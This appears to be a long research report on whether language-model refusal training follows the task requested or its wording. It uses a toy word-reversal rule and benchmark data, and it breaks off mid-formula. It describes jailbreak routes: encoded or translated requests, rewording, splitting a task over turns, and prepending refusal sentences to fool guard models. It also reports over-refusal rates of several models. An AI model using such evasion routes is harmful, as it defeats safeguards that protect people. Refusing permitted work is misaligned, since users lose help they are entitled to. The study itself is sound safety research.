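# Does safety training track the task being computed or the words describing it?

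## How models learn to refuse, and how the question arose

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. This is called refusal training. It works well on plainly worded requests, but the same request can be written as a question or an order, in French or Tamil, or as a line of code or an equation. A request's surface form is its words, language, notation and layout. Its task is what it asks the model to compute or produce. Roughly, two requests share a task when a correct answer to either would satisfy both equally.

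Developers want refusal to depend on the task, but every training example has both a task and a wording, and nothing in the example shows which one the refusal should depend on. A model that relies on wording may help with a harmful task because the words are unfamiliar (unsafe compliance), or refuse a harmless request because the words are alarming (over-refusal).

### From predicting text to refusing

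Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes that collection as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, can already refuse requests, though erratically. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that when a base model's answer opened with an apology, the model went on to refuse safe and unsafe requests alike, sometimes including a request to stop a Python process. It refused more selectively when the opening was built around the word "Okay". Refusal training therefore builds on an existing ability and mostly determines when the model refuses.

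Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests, pair each with the answer they want, and adjust the model's parameters until those answers become probable. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale, with 800 harmful instructions paired with direct refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Without the ordinary requests, a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly.

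Further training uses judgments of answers instead of finished examples. The model writes several answers, people or another model rate them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the common methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with AI feedback, and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The mix of requests needs care here too. For example, a set of 2,000 requests in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) contains 600 harmful ones, 700 ordinary ones and 700 harmless ones that look borderline.

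OpenAI has used both stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that fine-tuning taught models such as o3 to consult a written policy and then comply or refuse. In the next stage, the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded answers that were both safe and helpful.

### One set of examples, several rules

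Suppose a developer wants a model never to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a harmless stand-in for a real safety rule. The developer writes a hundred refusals to requests like "Convert 20 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit", changing only the number, and adds helpful answers to questions about cooking and history. After training, the model refuses all hundred conversions. It could have learned any of at least three rules that produce this result, and those rules would lead to different behavior if the requests changed.

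| Request | Rule about a word: refuse if "Fahrenheit" appears | Rule about style: refuse short orders starting with "Convert" | Rule about the task: refuse the conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert 20 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Who was Daniel Fahrenheit? | refuse | answer | answer |
| Convert 3 miles to kilometres. | answer | refuse | answer |
| It is 20 degrees in Paris. What would an American thermometer show? | answer | answer | refuse |

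Only the top row resembles the training data, and there the rules give the same answer. Fine-tuning selects only for fit to the examples, so the task rule gets no advantage from being the one the developer intended. Adding another thousand conversions in the same pattern would not change this, but adding examples like the lower rows would. Without them, the outcome depends on what the model learned in pretraining and on which rule is easiest to learn. Machine-learning researchers call a rule that fits the data for the wrong reason a shortcut, and Wang and colleagues argue that training on stock refusals encourages shortcuts because such refusals are so easy to imitate.

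Real refusal data are more varied than a hundred conversions, but they still leave much undetermined about what a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the text of the refusals to the same harmful requests. One version put a stock refusal sentence before an explanation, and another gave the explanation alone. After training on either version, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 2% of the harmful requests in the test set AdvBench. On the harmless requests in *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote to resemble harmful ones, the model complied with 39% after training with the stock sentence and 71% after training without it. When the explanation named the specific act the user had asked about, compliance was 80% on XSTest and 4% on AdvBench.

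The first two models looked the same on AdvBench alone. Because the answers differed, the experiment doesn't quite show identical data producing different rules. Compliance on a second harmful set also rose from 2% to 6% without the stock sentence. But the experiment does show that a model can refuse nearly everything it should on a standard test and still rely largely on alarming words.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, a deployed model. They asked it a technical question about igniting a fireworks material, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, it refused. This is a single pair chosen to illustrate their point, and the rewording also changed what a reader would guess about the person asking. They attribute the refusal to that change, arguing that refusal training had taught the model to judge the intent implied by the prompt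 rather than the danger of the information.

### How researchers score refusal

The standard test runs a fixed set of harmful requests through a model and has a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each answer helps. Mazeika and colleagues write the score as an average. In slightly simplified form, let *c*(*a*, *y*) equal 1 if answer *a* carries out the harmful behaviour *y*, and 0 if it does not. Over *N* requests,

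unsafe compliance rate = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*a*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) labels each answer as either fulfilling a request or refusing it. An answer fulfills the request if it contains substantial content that directly assists, even after an apology. Everything else counts as a refusal, including nonsense and a "Sure" followed by no help. A model that cannot read a request is therefore scored as though it had declined, which becomes a serious problem when requests are written in unusual forms.

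AdvBench, a long-used set of harmful requests, contains 520 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026). HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 110 of them involving images. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics, plus 8,800 variants made by changing the wording, language or encoding of each request in 20 ways. These variants address a defect in the older sets. Xie and colleagues point out that every AdvBench request is an order, not a question, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench together contain far more openly alarming words than realistic requests would. A model that refused only alarming orders would therefore do very well on AdvBench.

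A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so researchers also test models on harmless ones. XSTest has 250 safe requests with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe contrasts, most of them made by a minimal edit ("kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person"). Its annotators distinguish full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, where the model declines but then helps anyway. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 generated harmless requests of the kind models tend to refuse, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic requests as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

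The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones has since shrunk considerably. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of violating requests while refusing 0.08% of benign ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% on violating requests, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called that test saturated. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. Progress has not been entirely steady. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely over-refuses but gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Outside testers now score the two behaviors together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, does so with an index built from four public evaluations and one of its own. Near-perfect scores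 on a fixed set of requests still don't show whether a model is tracking the task or its wording, because a rule about words can produce them too.

The automatic judges used to detect refusals also need to be checked. Xie and colleagues compared several with more than 7,000 human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Searching answers for stock refusal phrases scored 37, GPT-4o scored 79, and a small model fine-tuned for the purpose scored 81. Phrase-matching did better in a test by Cui and colleagues, coming within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's verdicts on the two models they checked. This is probably because answers to harmless requests tend either to apologise or to help, whereas answers to reworded harmful ones often do both or neither. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which answers are cut off could shift phrase-matching scores by up to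 30%, and fixed theirs at 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

Judges can also learn shortcuts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied guard models, which classify requests and answers as harmful or not. In the training data of one of them, WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". Feng and colleagues added stock refusal sentences to the start of harmful answers, which they left otherwise unchanged. For 38% of these answers, at least one of three such sentences flipped WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful". Neutral sentences did so for under 1%. Two guards whose training data included more varied safe answers flipped on about 5%, close to their rate with neutral sentences. A judge like WildGuard may therefore underestimate how often a model complies, because the judge itself responds to the wording of a refusal even when the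 rest of the answer is harmful.

### Activations and the residual stream

All these scores are based only on the model's outputs, but researchers can also examine what happens inside it. A model splits its input into tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers at any point inside the model are called its activations. A list of numbers is also a point in a space of many dimensions, so researchers can check whether harmful and harmless requests fall in different regions. They can also look for a refusal direction, along which shifting the activations makes refusal more or less likely.

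Wang and colleagues plotted a model's activations at layer 22 after refusal training. Plain harmful requests were well separated from ordinary requests, but harmful requests in forms absent from the training data were mixed in with the ordinary ones. This is consistent with the training having taught the model to recognise one kind of wording, though the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to a few, so points that overlap in it may be separate in the full space.

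### Where the question came from

Soon after ChatGPT's release, users began trading ways to get answers it normally refused. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why these methods still worked after so much safety training, and proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but a user can write a request so that refusing it conflicts with the first two aims. The second cause, mismatched generalization, gave rise to the question this report addresses.

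The argument is that pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. From pretraining, a model learns to read many surface forms, including rare ones that no developer thought about, and its habit of following instructions carries over to them. Safety training contains few or no harmful requests in those forms, and the habit of refusing does not carry over as far. When a harmful request arrives in such a form, the model can read it and complies, unaffected by its training to refuse.

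Wei and colleagues supported this by comparing two models on harmful requests written in a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo misunderstood the requests or went off topic in 91% of cases. The more capable GPT-4 could read them, and it answered some that it refused in plain English. Its greater capability had created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not have. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not fix this weakness, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

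The models did refuse requests in one form and answer them in another, but the reason is conjecture. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its safety training data, so Wei and colleagues had to guess what it contained. They write that safety training "likely" lacked such inputs and that it is "plausible" that this explains the missing refusals, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is only indirect. Another possible explanation is that a model might process an unusual form well enough to answer but too poorly to detect the harm. In that case, the weak point is comprehension rather than the coverage of the refusal data.

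They called for open replications, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to one, since its training data are known. Their model refused plain harmful requests after only 800 examples but complied with many in unfamiliar forms, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet a larger set of plain examples also improved refusal on some of the unfamiliar forms, which counts against the view that a form must appear in the training data before a model can learn to refuse it. Wang and colleagues also drew up to 128 answers per request and kept the best, which reduced unsafe compliance by 60% on average. They infer that the model has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it reliably. That inference seems too strong, because with 128 draws even a slight tendency to refuse will produce at least one refusal.

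The evidence so far is compatible with two opposed answers. One is that training attaches refusal to surface form. Refusal would then lack invariance, so the decision would change when only the wording does. It would also lack sensitivity, so the decision would stay the same when the task becomes harmless but the wording barely changes. The opposite answer is that training attaches refusal to the task, using an understanding of harm the model already has from pretraining, and that failures occur when the model misreads the request. The model should then refuse harmful requests in any form it reads well. A third, mixed answer is that the model registers the task, but its decision also depends on the wording, and more so the less familiar the form of the request. If such a model were trained on the temperature rule, it would usually decline the question about the American thermometer, but it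 would also occasionally refuse to say who Daniel Fahrenheit was.

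## What it means for two requests to be the same task

To decide between these answers, researchers need pairs of requests that have the same task but different wording, and pairs that have nearly the same wording but different tasks. Roughly, two requests are the same task if a correct answer to either would satisfy both. This definition is enough to classify most pairs, but some need a more precise one.

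The difficulties are easier to see with a simpler rule than the ban on temperature conversion. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reverse a word. Anyone can check by eye whether an answer breaks this rule, and users can ask for a reversal in many notations.

### Five degrees of sameness

The plainest forbidden request is "Reverse the word 'lamp'", and the correct answer is "pmal". Other requests match it more or less closely.

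| Relation | What stays the same | Counterpart to "Reverse the word 'lamp'" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same string | every character | Reverse the word "lamp". |
| Same meaning | what the sentence says | Inverse le mot « lamp ». |
| Same input-output function | the output for every input | Evaluate `"lamp"[::-1]` in Python. |
| Same information in the answer | what the reader learns | Number the letters of "lamp", counting from the end. |
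| Same purpose or effect | what the user ends up with | Which website will write "lamp" backwards for me? |

The same words can request different tasks in different conversations. "Now do the same to 'lamp'" is forbidden if the user has just been reversing words and harmless if she has been capitalising them, so a request has to include the preceding conversation. Translating a reversal request preserves the task only if the quoted word stays untranslated, because changing "lamp" to "lampe" would change the correct answer from "pmal" to "epmal".

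The looser relations are harder to define. "Pmal" contains no information that "lamp" lacks, since anyone can work out one from the other. The answer only saves effort, and a numbered list of the letters saves almost as much. Sameness of purpose is broader still, since it covers the request for a website, even though a model that names one doesn't reverse the word itself.

Two requests are best treated as the same task when a correct answer to either would satisfy both, and would still do so if the same new input replaced the old one in each. The second condition separates "Reverse 'level'" from "Copy out 'level'", which have the same correct answer even though reversing and copying give different results for nearly every other word. This definition compares requests by their input-output function, with some tolerance for the format of the answer. A developer could choose another relation,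 such as shared purpose, and the choice affects what counts as a failure. If a model trained not to reverse words declines to reverse "lamp" but recommends a website that will do it, it has failed only under the definition based on purpose.

### Sense, reference and extension

Philosophers of language met a similar problem with names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces the modern treatment of that problem to an 1892 paper by Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, yet "the morning star is the evening star" can be news to someone in a way that "the morning star is the morning star" cannot. Frege concluded that an expression has a reference, the thing it picks out, and also a sense, which reflects the way it presents that thing. The expressions 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 likewise have the same reference but different senses.

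Swapping two expressions that refer to the same thing usually doesn't make a true sentence false. It can do so after "George knows that", because George may know that the morning star appears near sunrise without knowing that Venus does. Logicians call a context extensional if such swaps always preserve truth and intensional if they don't. Similarly, refusal is extensional with respect to the task if swapping one request for another that asks for the same task never changes the model's decision. Otherwise, refusal depends on how the user presents the task, much as George's knowledge depends on how someone names the planet. The parallel is loose because Frege was writing about the truth of sentences, not behaviour.

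Alonzo Church's *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941) defines two functions as the same in extension if they accept the same arguments and give the same value for each. They can still differ in intension, if their rules differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of *x* + 1 and (*x* + 2) − 1, which agree on every number but follow different rules. Church thought "difference in meaning" was vague and did not pick one version of it as the true one. He allowed any criterion stricter than sameness of values, so there are many notions of a function in intension, with "various degrees of intensionality".

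A program that reverses a word letter by letter and one that does it in a single step use different procedures but produce the same output. A rule against reversing words should ignore that difference, because the user receives the same thing. Tasks should therefore be compared by extension, meaning which output goes with each input, although no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether their extensions match. But when a user asks for the method itself, as in "Show me how a loop reverses a word", the choice of procedure is part of the task.

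Church's notation also lets us define the smallest change of surface form precisely, as renaming a variable. In λ*x*(*x*² + *x*)², λ*x* marks *x* as a placeholder, or bound variable, so λ*y*(*y*² + *y*)² denotes the same function. Church later considered three accounts, of widely differing strictness, of when two names share a sense. Renaming a bound variable preserves the sense on all three. So a model whose refusals depended on whether the user called a bound variable *k* or *m* would be reacting to a difference that doesn't change the sense even on the strictest account.

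The distinction between extension and intension also helps explain why training examples don't determine which rule a model learns. In *Meaning and Necessity*, Rudolf Carnap took the extension of a predicate to be the class of things it applies to, and its intension to be the property it expresses. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings but express different properties. Likewise, "contains the word 'reverse'" and "asks for a word to be reversed" can apply to exactly the same requests in a training set, even though a question about a car's reverse gear fits only the first.

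### Invariance and sensitivity

Let *x* be a request together with its context, *t*(*x*) its task and *s*(*x*) its surface form. Let *R*(*x*) be the refusal decision, equal to 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The two rival hypotheses are then

task tracking: *R*(*x*) = *f*(*t*(*x*)) for some function *f*,

word tracking: *R*(*x*) = *g*(*s*(*x*)) for some function *g*.

Under task tracking, *R* depends only on the request's task, so any two requests with the same task get the same decision. Under word tracking, any two requests with the same surface form get the same decision. The surface form *s*(*x*) should include only what a reader could list without working out what the request asks for, such as vocabulary, language, sentence type, notation and layout. If it recorded every character and the whole context, it would also determine the task, and every possible model would count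 as word tracking.

Invariance means that *R* stays the same when only *s*(*x*) changes. This alone does not show that *R* depends on the task, because a model that refuses every request, or never refuses, is perfectly invariant. Such a model also satisfies both definitions at once, since a constant *R* depends on neither the task nor the wording.

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose a strong form of safety generalization as a goal: a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every input with an equivalent meaning. A model that refuses everything would meet this definition. To guard against that, they also built sets of harmless requests, 1,200 with toxic words and 1,200 without.

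The missing requirement is sensitivity, which means that *R* should change when the task changes from forbidden to permitted, even if the wording barely changes. Suppose a model ignores its input and refuses at random with probability *p*. On a pair of requests with the same task, it makes the same decision on both with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². On a pair with one forbidden and one permitted task, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.99 it scores 98% on invariance and 1% on sensitivity, and its sensitivity is at most 25% for any *p*. The forbidden and permitted requests need similar wording, because if one says "reverse" and the other is about Peru, a model that tracks words will also pass.

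Research on image recognition first paired these two properties. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that deep networks are both too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and too invariant to many that do. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), fixing one fault can worsen the other. A classifier trained to ignore all small changes in an image can miss those that alter what the image shows, because numerical distance between images is only a crude guide to how similar they look. Spelling is an equally crude guide to whether two requests are the same task. "Reverse the word 'lamp'" and "Rehearse the word 'lamp'" are different tasks, though they differ by very few letters. A developer who trained a model to treat all slightly edited requests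 alike would risk making it miss such differences, but might avoid this by pairing requests by task.

Researchers have built both kinds of test for language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) borrows from software engineering to define invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the prediction unchanged, and directional expectation tests, in which it should change the prediction in a known way. The tester needs to know only how the two predictions should relate, not the correct label for either input. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) has experts make small edits that change the correct label. These sets give only an upper bound on how well a model's decisions match the true boundary, since the model may fail on edits the experts didn't think of. Failing a well-made pair is therefore stronger evidence that a model doesn't track the task than passing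 is evidence that it does.

### The two-by-two test

For the word-reversal rule, the simplest form of word tracking is to refuse whenever "reverse" appears. The table shows what this form predicts for six requests. The correct answer to each of the first five is "pmal".

| Request | Form | Task tracking | Word tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the word "lamp". | plain English | refuse | refuse |
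| Inverse le mot « lamp ». | French | refuse | answer |
| What is the value of `"lamp"[::-1]`? | line of code | refuse | answer |
| Let *w* = "lamp", with letters *w*₁ to *w*₄. Write *w*₄*w*₃*w*₂*w*₁. | index notation | refuse | answer |
| Let *k* = "lamp". Write *k* from its last letter to its first. | bound variable | refuse | answer |
| What does the reverse gear in a car do? | plain English | answer | refuse |

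Sorting requests by wording and by task gives four cells.

| | Task: reverse a word | Task: something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **"Reverse" appears** | Reverse the word "lamp". *Both hypotheses: refuse.* | What does the reverse gear in a car do? *Task tracking: answer. Word tracking: refuse.* |
| **"Reverse" does not appear** | What is the value of `"lamp"[::-1]`? *Task tracking: refuse. Word tracking: answer.* | What is the capital of Peru? *Both hypotheses: answer.* |

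The hypotheses predict different behavior only in the top-right and bottom-left cells. A refusal in the top right is an over-refusal, and an answer in the bottom left stands in for unsafe compliance. A test set of plainly worded forbidden requests and ordinary questions fills only the other two cells, so it can't distinguish the hypotheses.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested real safety requests in all four cells. The model refused 100% of harmful requests with or without alarming words, but it refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words and 8% without them. These results don't fit either pure hypothesis. The task clearly matters more, but alarming words might also have some effect on harmful requests, which the test couldn't detect because the model refused all of them even without such words.

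A full test also needs harmless requests in each unusual form. Otherwise, a model that had learned to refuse anything containing code would appear to recognise the reversal. Asking for `"lamp".upper()`, which capitalises the word, would show whether the model was refusing code in general. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) applies this principle to training data by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same set of forms, so that form alone does not predict harm.

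A model that misreads the line of code and replies "palm" may be scored as having refused. With the stand-in rule, the developer can easily check for this by running the same requests before training the model on the rule, and keep only the forms in which the model reverses words correctly.

At ordinary settings, *R*(*x*) is better treated as a probability, because models usually choose their words partly at random and a decision can change between runs on the same request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran 370 harmful requests five times each, unchanged, with the randomness setting at zero. The wording of the answers often varied, but for the two models checked, no request that first drew a safe answer later drew an unsafe one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026)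 sampled four answers to each of a set of harmless requests that models had refused. Depending on the model, between 2% and 14% of those requests drew a mixture of refusals and help.

In a deployed product, a separate classifier may also block a request before the model has finished answering it. On the hard subset of OR-Bench's harmless requests, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, while the model itself wrote a refusal to only 6.2%. A tester who counted both as refusals would mostly be measuring the classifier rather than the effect of the model's refusal training.

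### Hard cases

Some requests are hard to classify as either asking about a task or asking for it to be done. Nineteenth-century London street sellers used a slang made of reversed words, which gave English "yob" from "boy". "Why did street sellers talk in reversed words?" is a question about history, and a good answer doesn't have to reverse anything. "What did street sellers get when they reversed 'boy'?" is also about history, but answering it correctly means giving the reversed word. Both questions are in the past tense, so tense doesn't determine whether the answer must contain a reversed word. Researchers who change a request's tense in an experiment therefore have to check that it still calls for the same answer.

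Zhou and colleagues had a model judge whether each rewording of a harmful request kept the original intent. It approved 91.9% of paraphrases and 93.8% of Chinese translations, but only 82.4% of versions recast as indirect or hypothetical questions. Some of these recast versions had turned a practical request into an abstract one. A model that answers such a version may be responding to a real change of task, in which case it would be a mistake to count the answer as a failure of invariance.

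Questions about detection are harder to classify. A user who asks "Is 'pmal' the reverse of 'lamp'?" wants the model to check a reversal, not make one. A single "yes" only confirms what the user already wrote, but four different letters have just 24 orders, so a user could find the answer by asking at most 23 such questions. "How can a teacher spot reversed words in an essay?" is safer, because a good answer describes general signs, such as words that begin with "pm". Similarly, advice on recognising a fraudulent email overlaps with advice on writing one, but usually leaves a would-be fraudster with most of the work. How much work an answer saves the user seems a better guide to whether two requests are the same task than whether their answers mention the same facts.

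A user can also split a task across several requests. "Reverse the last two letters of 'lamp'" gives "pm", and "Reverse the first two" gives "al". Neither request reverses the word, but a user who makes both can join the answers to get "pmal". If *t* applies to each message separately, both are permitted. If it applies to the conversation, the second message completes a forbidden task. Broomfield and colleagues take the second view, treating a request split over several turns as equivalent to the same text sent at once. That works once the whole request has arrived. It doesn't settle how to handle the first half when nobody knows whether a second will follow, so the developer has to decide how much of a procedure is too much.

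### Does a request have a single task?

These cases suggest a more general objection, which is that a request may have no single task apart from its context and the purpose behind it. A person may ask how a lock opens in the same words whether she is locked out of her own house or about to enter someone else's. Some safety rules are about purpose. If the objection is right, *t*(*x*) has no definite value, and a model that reacts to wording may be behaving sensibly, since wording is often the best available evidence of what a person wants. OpenAI's example, in which o3 refused a fireworks question only when it was suspiciously worded, could be read this way. Broomfield and colleagues concede that there is no universal standard of semantic distance. Their definition also requires two equivalent requests to be equally harmful, so anyone applying it must first judge the harm.

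Human judges don't always supply a firm standard either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people's harm ratings on pairs of requests and distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. Raters can give very different scores to requests that mean the same thing, and they can rate the less harmful of two requests as more harmful by over 15 points. But identifying these inconsistencies still requires someone to decide first which requests are equivalent and which of two is more harmful.

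A test doesn't need to assign a task to every request. It needs only enough pairs for which judges agree on whether the two requests are the same task, just as a test of colour vision can leave out the shades that people argue about. Such pairs are not hard to find. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds some by keeping a named event or institution and changing the request from explaining it to advocating for a side. Other pairs use words such as "shoot" and "attack" in discussions of games or election campaigns. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* sorts 7,664 requests from public refusal tests into 5,914 benign, 601 harmful and 1,149 controversial ones, so a tester could set aside the disputed 15% and still have plenty left. Disputed requests may be more common in ordinary use, because people who build test sets often aim for clear cases.

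Judges can also agree well on what a model did. Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic judge with a human on 185 answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.86 on unsafe compliance and 0.91 on refusal. They have weaker evidence that the reworded requests kept their intent, because it comes from the same automatic judge, with no human check. If that judge responds to wording, as some guard models do, the wording that leads a model to refuse a reworded request could also lead the judge to approve it as having the same intent.

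I find the reply convincing as a defence of the test, but it limits the results.

Agreed pairs can show whether refusal follows the task when the task is clear. But a model could pass every test on these pairs and still rely on wording in the disputed cases, where a developer might most want to know what it is doing.

The word-reversal rule avoids disputes about harm, since anyone can check whether "pmal" is "lamp" backwards. But it can't test one of the main explanations for task tracking, that models rely on an understanding of harm acquired in pretraining. Reversing a word is harmless, so that understanding wouldn't help a model extend the rule from English to French or code. A model might therefore track words under this rule but still track tasks when requests are actually harmful.

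## Alarming words in harmless tasks

A model that never reverses words should still explain what a car's reverse gear does. Real examples include asking how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. These requests belong in the cell of the two-by-two test where the words suggest harm but the task is harmless.

### How researchers build the tests

Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 safe requests in XSTest by hand. The requests resemble unsafe ones in ten different ways, with 25 requests for each. Some use a word with two senses, such as "coke", or a figure of speech, such as killing time. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless object, such as weeds, or use it in a harmless setting, such as a video game. Others ask about definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters.

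In 2023 they tested several models on the set. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, those figures were 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 safe requests, 13 of them about fictional characters' private details. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe requests, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe contrasts.

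Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models rely too heavily on certain words. They suggest that "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety training data, though they couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published it. Weak comprehension is a less likely cause, since the Llama 2 model was ten times the size of Mistral 7B and generally more capable.

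Llama 2's answers complicate this account. It fully refused 24 of the 25 requests with a safe setting, even though it mostly recognised the setting. For example, when asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". When a request used a figure of speech, it often rejected the literal meaning and then answered the intended one, so it had understood the request. The alarming word seems to have determined how the answer began, but the rest still depended on the task.

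XSTest is small and newer models find it easy, so Cui and colleagues automated the process for OR-Bench. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote every request as five harmless ones that other models might refuse. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The hard subset contains the requests that passed this vote but that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

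Because the hard subset was chosen for being refused, harmful requests would tend to collect in it, so some apparent over-refusals may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the 80,000 approved requests are actually harmful, but that could be about 1,440 requests, which is more than the whole hard subset. Many of the harmless requests are also less clear-cut than XSTest's. One asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area, safely and legally, for an inspection.

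In 2024, Llama 2 70B refused 96% of the prompts in the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus 91%, GPT-4o 7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3%. Models that refused fewer harmless prompts sometimes refused fewer toxic ones too. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57% to 13% over three releases, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic requests.

### Refusal rates in 2026

*FalseReject* (2025) adds 16,000 generated requests that look toxic but are harmless, across 44 categories. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports how six models responded in August 2026 to part of this set and to the older sets. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models both classified it as one. The table gives refusals written by the models themselves, as percentages.

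| Model | XSTest, safe requests | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench, harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

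The first column is close to zero, so these models now rarely refuse to help kill a Python process. The next two columns are much higher and vary widely between models.

Opus 5's row is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the model has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But its users are also subject to a separate Anthropic classifier, which blocked 13.0% of FalseReject requests, 34.6% of HarmBench requests and many OR-Bench requests. If those blocks count as refusals, the rank correlation between the OR-Bench and HarmBench columns is 0.89, the same as Cui and colleagues found in 2024 with their own toxic requests. Six models are too few to read much into the matching figure, but the models that refuse harmful requests more often still tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

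Some models refuse far more in specialist fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of 60 trials on benign biology research prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of trials on the whole set, which also includes borderline prompts. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that refusals pushed Fable 5's raw scores below those of three other models, although it matched or beat them on the questions it answered. On the medical question set MedQA, it missed 258 questions, and the other three all answered 215 of those correctly. Few of these questions are likely to resemble XSTest's puns and figures of speech, so the subject alone may be enough to cause a refusal.

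### How harmless cues become triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. In one example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes a polite opening, "Can you help me", and an innocent activity, making a video. Because training pairs the whole request with a refusal, both of these also come to predict refusal. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

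The training objective shows why this happens. In simplified form, fine-tuning minimises

loss = *α* Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − *α*) Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer).

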